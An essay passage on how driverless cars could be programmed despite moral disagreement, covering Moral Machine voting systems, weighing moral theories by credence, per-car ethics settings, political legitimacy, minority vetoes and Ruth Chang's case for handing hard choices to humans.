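Companies have to program their cars while people still disagree about morality. In 2016 the Harvard psychologist and philosopher Joshua Greene wrote in *Science* that we must work out how to make our values "clear and consistent" before we can give them to machines. His remark, quoted in Science News' *Moral dilemma could put brakes on driverless cars*, accompanied surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues in which people approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers but did not want to buy one. According to The Hastings Center's *Driverless Cars*, Greene wanted moral theories or training criteria precise enough to determine which rights people have and which trade-offs are just.

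Human drivers don't have to agree on a moral theory first. Driving tests cover skills such as giving way and parking, not ethics, and two drivers who disagree about the footbridge case can share a road for decades. Daniel Callahan, the bioethicist who wrote the Hastings Center essay, expected self-driving cars to arrive in a similar way, without an exact moral algorithm. Buyers would refuse dangerous cars, insurers would charge more for uncertain risks, regulators would look for defects, and people would reach sensible agreements democratically.

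Greene could reply that vague values will not do because software must produce some output for every input, but definite instructions do not require consistent values. A committee could adopt the definite instruction "Brake hard and stay in lane" even if one member thinks swerving is killing, another distrusts the cameras, and a third is worried about lawsuits. *How Driverless Cars Think* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2018), by two Carnegie Mellon philosophers, argues that developers may defensibly put either of two competing values first, or balance them, but have to choose. It calls for a public debate about what developers should disclose about that choice.

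Greene is right that some inconsistencies matter. If engineers copied the public's judgments, a car might treat people differently because of details that nobody thinks important, such as the wording that changed people's answers in the mine experiments. Engineers would need to remove such contradictions, but they could do so without knowing whether utilitarianism is true.

Waiting for agreement could also lead to more deaths. Rahwan (2020), in *What Moral Decisions Should Driverless Cars Make*, calculated that 60 million people would die on the roads over the next 50 years at the current rate. He was arguing against waiting for perfectly safe technology, but his argument also applies to keeping the cars off the road until philosophers agree. It does not apply to people who would let the cars drive under a provisional rule while the debate continues.

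Suppose a committee is considering a car whose brakes have failed, with five people ahead and one to the side. If the members all accepted the same complete moral theory, they could in principle work out what the car should do in this and every other case. They might instead agree only that it should swerve, some because this saves four lives and others because it redirects an existing threat. That would settle this case but not one where the single person is standing on the pavement. If they could not agree on a verdict, they might still accept whatever parliament decided by a fair procedure. Or they might agree only on a limit, such as that the car must ignore everyone's age, and leave the rest open.

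### Letting people vote

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, accepted that nobody has a specification of the true ethical principles and proposed using people's votes instead. They built a system from 18.3 million answers by 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine website. It works in four steps:

1. Voters compare pairs of outcomes and pick the one they prefer.
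2. The software estimates how much weight each voter gives to 23 features, such as the number of victims and whether they are passengers.
3. It averages the weights of all the voters.
4. In an emergency, the car uses the average weights to score every available outcome and picks the highest.

The car would take the last step only if it had no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law did not settle what to do. The averaging happens beforehand because a car has no time to run a million separate models. The researchers tested this shortcut on 3,000 dilemmas by comparing it with a fuller vote among a sample of the modelled voters. The two methods chose the same outcome in 98.2 per cent of dilemmas with two options and 95.1 per cent of those with ten.

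So the average is a good substitute for the vote, but the vote itself could still be wrong. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) points out that the team called the system's decisions "credible" but never directly equated "credible" with "ethical". The models of individual voters may also be poor. Each voter answered only about 14 questions. In a simulation with just ten features, even 30 answers per voter led to the right winner 84.3 per cent of the time.

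Votes can also fail to produce a winner. In the earlier cyclist example, different measures of risk ranked trajectories A, B and C differently, so three voters who each care about a different measure would also rank them differently.

| What the voter wants to minimise | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk | B | A | C |
| Difference in risk | C | B | A |
| Worst harm | A | C | B |

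B beats A by two votes to one, A beats C by two to one, and C beats B by two to one. Each voter's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. If the voters first compare two trajectories and then compare the winner with the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes would choose where the car goes.

Noothigattu and colleagues avoid such circles because their system gives every outcome a single number, which puts the outcomes in order. The result may still not be sensible. Suppose each of the three voters gives 1 to the best trajectory on their measure, 0 to the worst, and a proportionate score to the one in between. The average scores are 0.52 for A, 0.53 for B and 0.60 for C, so the car takes C. The passenger and the cyclist, who have no vote, would both reject C because it exposes each of them to more risk than either A or B.

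The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that voting rules based on rankings cannot avoid all such problems when there are three or more options. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020) explains what the theorem means for machines. If a rule without any randomness always respects unanimous preferences and never lets an extra option change the choice between two others, it must follow one voter.

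Averaged scores escape the theorem by using the strength of people's preferences as well as their order. But someone then has to compare one person's strength of preference with another's. In the voting system, the chance that a voter prefers outcome x to outcome z is

Φ(β · (x − z))

where β is the voter's list of weights and Φ turns a score into a probability using the bell curve. Suppose two groups differ only in that one has an extra member. A voter who spares the larger group 75 per cent of the time gets a weight of 0.67 on numbers, while one who does so 97.5 per cent of the time gets 1.96. The more predictable voter therefore has about three times as much influence on this feature, although answering predictably is not the same as caring more.

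Averaging also gives minorities less than a proportional share of influence. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, analysed a population of two groups, each with members who all agree with one another. Their formulas imply that the minority's influence shrinks as the groups disagree more. A 30 per cent minority gets its way in about 26 per cent of disputed dilemmas if the groups agree on half of all dilemmas, but in only about 13 per cent if they agree on a sixth.

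Strategic voting makes this worse. The majority can exaggerate the weights it reports to get the average it wants, whatever the minority reports. Feffer and colleagues proved that if the groups reach a point where neither gains by changing its report, the majority wins every dispute. Drawing one voter at random and following that person's preferences would remove the reason to exaggerate and give each group its proportionate share. But whether a car hit a particular pedestrian could then depend on the draw.

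Proportionate influence may not be the right aim anyway. If 30 per cent of voters wanted cars to spare executives, the other voters would not be obliged to let cars do so in three crashes out of ten. Harris's objection that a vote cannot make a killing permissible applies even to a perfectly fair vote.

### Weighing moral theories by credence

People who doubt their own moral views could try to build that doubt into the machine. Bogosian proposed this approach for machines in 2017, hoping to address two problems, according to *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023). Moral disagreement makes it hard for engineers, policymakers and philosophers to work together, and anyone who picks just one of the many competing theories will probably pick wrongly.

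The best-known method, which MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord's *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) discusses, is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. Every theory gets a credence, a number between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be true. Each act gets a score under each theory, called its choiceworthiness. The machine multiplies each score by the credence in that theory, adds up the results for each act, and chooses the act with the highest total.

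Suppose the designers have a credence of 0.6 in a utilitarian theory and 0.4 in a deontological one. Five people are on the track and one is on the branch, and staying put scores 0 on both theories. The sacrificial choice scores +4 on the utilitarian theory, because it saves a net four lives, and −k on the deontological theory, because it kills someone. Its expected choiceworthiness is

0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × k = 2.4 − 0.4k

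The machine's choice depends on k, the number of utilitarian points that the wrong of killing is worth. The machine makes the sacrificial choice if k is less than 6 and stays put if k is more than 6. Neither theory provides a value for k. Deontologists say that killing is worse than letting die, but they don't say by how many points.

Ecoffet and Lehman used scores for a simple trolley case that make k equal to 1, so their machine would favour the sacrifice at these credences. They did not defend this as the true exchange rate. They thought it was unclear how anyone could put theories with such different aims on a common scale, and in the rest of their work they looked for methods that don't need one.

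A very large k causes another difficulty. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) describes a firefighting robot that can enter only one of two rooms. One person has collapsed in the room on the right. The room on the left is behind a closed door, and there is a 50 per cent chance that the four people who were inside have already escaped. The robot's designers have a credence of 0.99 in utilitarianism, which favours the left room because entering it would save two people on average. Their remaining credence of 0.01 is in a deontological theory that requires the robot to save the person it can see.

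| | Utilitarian score | Deontological score | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Right room | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

The robot goes right, although its designers are 99 per cent sure of a theory that favours going left. Philosophers call this fanaticism, because a theory that hardly anyone believes can determine the choice if the values it assigns are large enough. An absolute prohibition would be even more extreme. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* discusses how someone who thinks it is always wrong to kill an innocent person should judge acts that carry a tiny risk of doing so. If k were infinite and the prohibition covered such risks, giving it any credence at all would rule out every car journey.

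Szabo and colleagues propose choosing the act with the highest median score, weighting each theory by its credence. This stops the deontological theory from determining the robot's choice. But with only two theories, the weighted median is always the score given by the more credible one. In the trolley example, the theory with a credence of 0.4 would have no influence, however bad the killing was on that theory.

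Another proposal is to rescale the scores so that every theory's scores have the same spread. Ecoffet and Lehman found that this works well in several trolley cases, but that adding an option nobody wants can change the result. They added a "doomsday" button that harms a huge number of people, scoring −300 on the utilitarian theory and −10 on the deontological one. In a single dilemma with five people on the track, a machine using this method turns the trolley if its credence in utilitarianism is above 0.5. With the button available, the credence has to be above about 0.89, so a machine with a credence of 0.6 would no longer turn the trolley. The button widens the range of utilitarian scores so much that, after rescaling, the difference between one death and five almost disappears.

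Designers could instead rank the theories, so that a lower one matters only when the higher ones do not settle the choice. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) uses such a ranking, but it needs another method when the designers have no preference between two theories, which is when they are most uncertain. Designers could also follow only the most credible theory, but Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that this can lead to a series of choices that is worse, in expected moral value, on every theory the person takes seriously. He thinks the same problem affects other methods that avoid comparing theories, including the rescaling.

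Hughes and Nguyen (2026), in *The Hard Part Is ∆*, recommend fixing the common scale in advance and recording it, so that outsiders can check how a machine reached its decision. They show that modest changes in credence can reverse a choice. In the trolley example with k at 20, the sacrifice is the better option if credence in utilitarianism is 0.9, but not if it is 0.7. They suggest that in such unstable cases a machine should offer people a limited set of options or pass the decision on, rather than force an answer.

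This is useful advice about transparency, but people still have to agree on the scale and the credences. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest that the credences could come from the designer's beliefs or a survey of the people affected. A survey would make the method another kind of vote, this one on theories, and the share of people who believe a theory is not the probability that it is true.

### One setting for everyone or a knob in each car

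Perhaps people do not need to agree if each can choose for themselves. In *The Ethical Knob* (2017), Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor imagined a dial that lets passengers set how a car treats them in an unavoidable crash. The settings range from putting other people first, through giving everyone equal weight, to putting the passengers first. The manufacturer would only have to make sure the car followed the passenger's choice. Millar's proposal for the tunnel case was similar.

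Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued the same year for a mandatory ethics setting, because letting owners choose their own would lead to a prisoner's dilemma, the kind of social dilemma that Bonnefon and colleagues had described. The table applies this dilemma to the earlier example, in which a million people walk and ride equally often and 100 crashes a year each force a choice between one passenger and ten pedestrians. It shows one owner's yearly risk of death, in chances per 10,000.

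| Owner's setting | Everyone else minimises deaths | Everyone else protects passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise deaths | 1 | 11 |
| Protect the passenger | 0 | 10 |

Each person is safer with a protective car whatever the others choose, so free choice leaves everyone with a risk of 10 instead of 1. They would all gain from a law that required cars to minimise deaths, even if none of them cared about anyone else. The argument is strong because it requires no agreement about morality.

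The argument depends on how many people are at risk inside and outside the car, though. If each crash set one passenger against one pedestrian, everybody's risk would be 1 whether all cars protected passengers or all cars sacrificed them, so self-interest would give no reason to make either setting compulsory. Even in the original example, somebody who rides everywhere and never walks is not in a prisoner's dilemma, because that person is safest when every car protects its passengers. Like the ex ante argument for swerving, Gogoll and Müller's argument works for people whose chances of being inside and outside a car are not too different.

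The psychologist Kurt Gray suggested a different compromise to Science News, in which every car protects its passengers. He said accidents would still decline because the cars would not speed, drive drunk or text. He may be right, and buyers would probably like this setting. In the table, however, it would leave everyone with a risk of 10 when they could have had 1. Accidents would decline for the same reasons under the other settings, so the decline is not a reason to choose this one.

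A law could also combine the two approaches by setting a minimum. Every car would have to give other people at least as much weight as its passengers, but a passenger could turn the knob further to accept more risk for a stranger's sake. The elderly passenger who wanted to hit the wall to save a child could do so, but nobody could set a car to put its passengers' safety ahead of a pedestrian's. The law would need an exception for children and other passengers who had not agreed to the extra risk. It would also be of little use in robotaxis, where passengers may share a car with strangers or never look at the settings.

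The minimum itself would need public approval. The paper by Bonnefon and colleagues, reproduced in Science in the Classroom's *Driving on autopilot*, calls for a discussion of the rules people will accept both as citizens and as car owners.

### Political agreement without moral agreement

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel argued that designers should look for principles that people with different moral beliefs can accept as fair, rather than try to find the true moral theory and build it in. Szabo and colleagues cite him as warning that society may not endorse a machine that follows a single theory. Himmelreich had already reached a similar conclusion about cars, arguing that trolley cases need a political answer.

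Someone who thinks a speed limit of 30 kilometres an hour is absurdly slow will usually accept that it is the law, because an elected council set the limit, published it, heard objections and can change it. Political philosophers call such a decision legitimate. A legitimate rule may be mistaken, but those who disagree have a reason to put up with it while they argue against it. A rule for crashes could also be legitimate if a legislature adopted it openly and the people it put at risk had a say.

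A manufacturer can't provide this through its terms of service, because pedestrians never sign them. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) argues that we should ask whether an AI system is aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost. A car may do exactly what its maker and passengers want and still be badly aligned with the interests of cyclists. LaCroix concludes that better engineering alone cannot settle whose interests count, so alignment needs continuing institutions through which affected people can contest the objectives.

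In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025), the philosophers Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov examine three current techniques: crowdsourcing; reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a system's outputs guide its training; and constitutional AI, in which developers write principles for the system to follow. They argue that where reasonable people disagree, none of these methods gives enough reason to think that a controversial output is right, or makes it politically legitimate.

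Their objection applies well to the experiments with cars. The voting system took its votes from whoever happened to visit a website, and the two college raters who trained the Ethical Decision Head represented only themselves. People could at least inspect a constitution written by a carmaker, but writing a rule down does not give a company the authority to impose it on pedestrians. The objection is weaker if a method only informs a public decision. A parliament could read the Moral Machine results, hear from cyclists and carmakers, and then pass a law that departs from all of their views.

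Even a vote in parliament isn't always enough. Germany's parliament passed the law on hijacked aircraft, but the constitutional court struck it down because it violated the passengers' rights. An agreed procedure usually comes with limits on what it can be used to decide, and some researchers have tried to work out how a society could agree on those limits alone.

*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) studies methods for ruling out options without picking a single winner. Each voter ranks the options and marks the ones she finds acceptable. The paper gives three reasons for ruling an option out: too few people accept it, it places a disproportionate burden on a minority, or a clearly better option exists.

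Their protection for minorities works as a veto. A group can block an option if all its members find it unacceptable and the share of options they all prefer to it is greater than 1 minus the group's share of the voters. For example, if a quarter of the voters walk everywhere and there are ten possible crash policies, those voters can block a policy if they all find it unacceptable and all prefer the same eight others. A larger group needs fewer preferred alternatives, so it can block policies that its members rank higher. This guards against the problem that Feffer and colleagues found, since no majority can outvote the veto.

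The veto alone would let through policies that hardly anyone likes, so Dong and colleagues also designed a version that blocks any policy without majority support. They tested their methods on 60 sets of 100 policies, using moral weights estimated for 137 voters from Moral Machine data. In all 60 sets, at least one policy was acceptable to every voter. However, the researchers simulated which policies each voter would accept instead of asking the real people. If the voters had been more demanding, there might have been no policy that all of them could accept.

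Agreeing on limits also leaves the final choice open. Dong and colleagues leave it to a later decision, and their methods may sometimes rule out every option, even though a car about to crash has to go somewhere. Limits on what the software may consider are less likely to cause this problem. A car can always obey the German rule against weighing people's ages, because it can ignore them. But a ban on hitting anyone on the pavement and a ban on hitting any child in the road may be impossible to obey together, and the people who wrote them would then need to agree on which comes first.

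### Handing hard choices to people

Some disagreement may persist because neither side has made a mistake. In *Human in the Loop!*, the philosopher Ruth Chang describes hard choices between options that are "on a par", meaning that they are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equally good. For example, a career as a doctor and one as an architect may each be better in some ways, without either being at least as good as the other overall.

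Philosophers distinguish a hard choice from a tie by imagining a small improvement to one option. Suppose someone thinks that killing the passenger in the tunnel is neither better nor worse than killing the child. If the options were equal, any small advantage should settle the matter. But if driving on would also save the passenger's dog, hardly anybody would conclude that the car should run over the child, so the options were probably not equal to begin with. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, notes that a minority of philosophers instead think one option in such cases is better and we just don't know which.

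If Chang is right, making our values as clear and consistent as Greene wanted would not always produce an answer. She thinks people resolve hard choices by committing to one option, and that they should not settle them just by tossing a coin. She therefore proposes designing machines that recognise hard choices and bring in a human.

Current planning software would have trouble recognizing when two options are on a par, meaning that neither is better but they aren't equal either. Wang points out that a typical car adds safety, comfort and progress into a single score, so one trajectory always scores higher than the other or they score the same. Software could instead list all the options that no other option beats on every count, but that list would contain easy choices as well as hard ones. In Wang's example, preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake would both be on it, because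 preventing the Holocaust provides no cake.

Wang also argues that asking a human is often not enough. A car in an emergency is one example. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, a car stops from 50 kilometres an hour in two seconds and from 100 in four. If its brakes work but it still can't avoid hitting a person standing ahead, it will hit them in less time than that. A passenger would have to look up from a book, understand the scene, compare the options and answer before then, and a car with enough time to ask could usually stop instead. In San Francisco, the Cruise car had 0.78 seconds.

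Chang's proposal suits slower decisions better. An officer considering a drone strike on a building may have minutes or days, and a machine that detected a conflict between civilian lives and military advantage could wait for her decision, as long as the delay caused no deaths. For cars, people would have to settle the hard choices beforehand, when they set the weight the planner gives each risk, and they would have months to hear from passengers and pedestrians. If the options are on a par, two countries could settle them differently without either being wrong, and a car crossing the border would have to switch rules, as it already does with speed limits.
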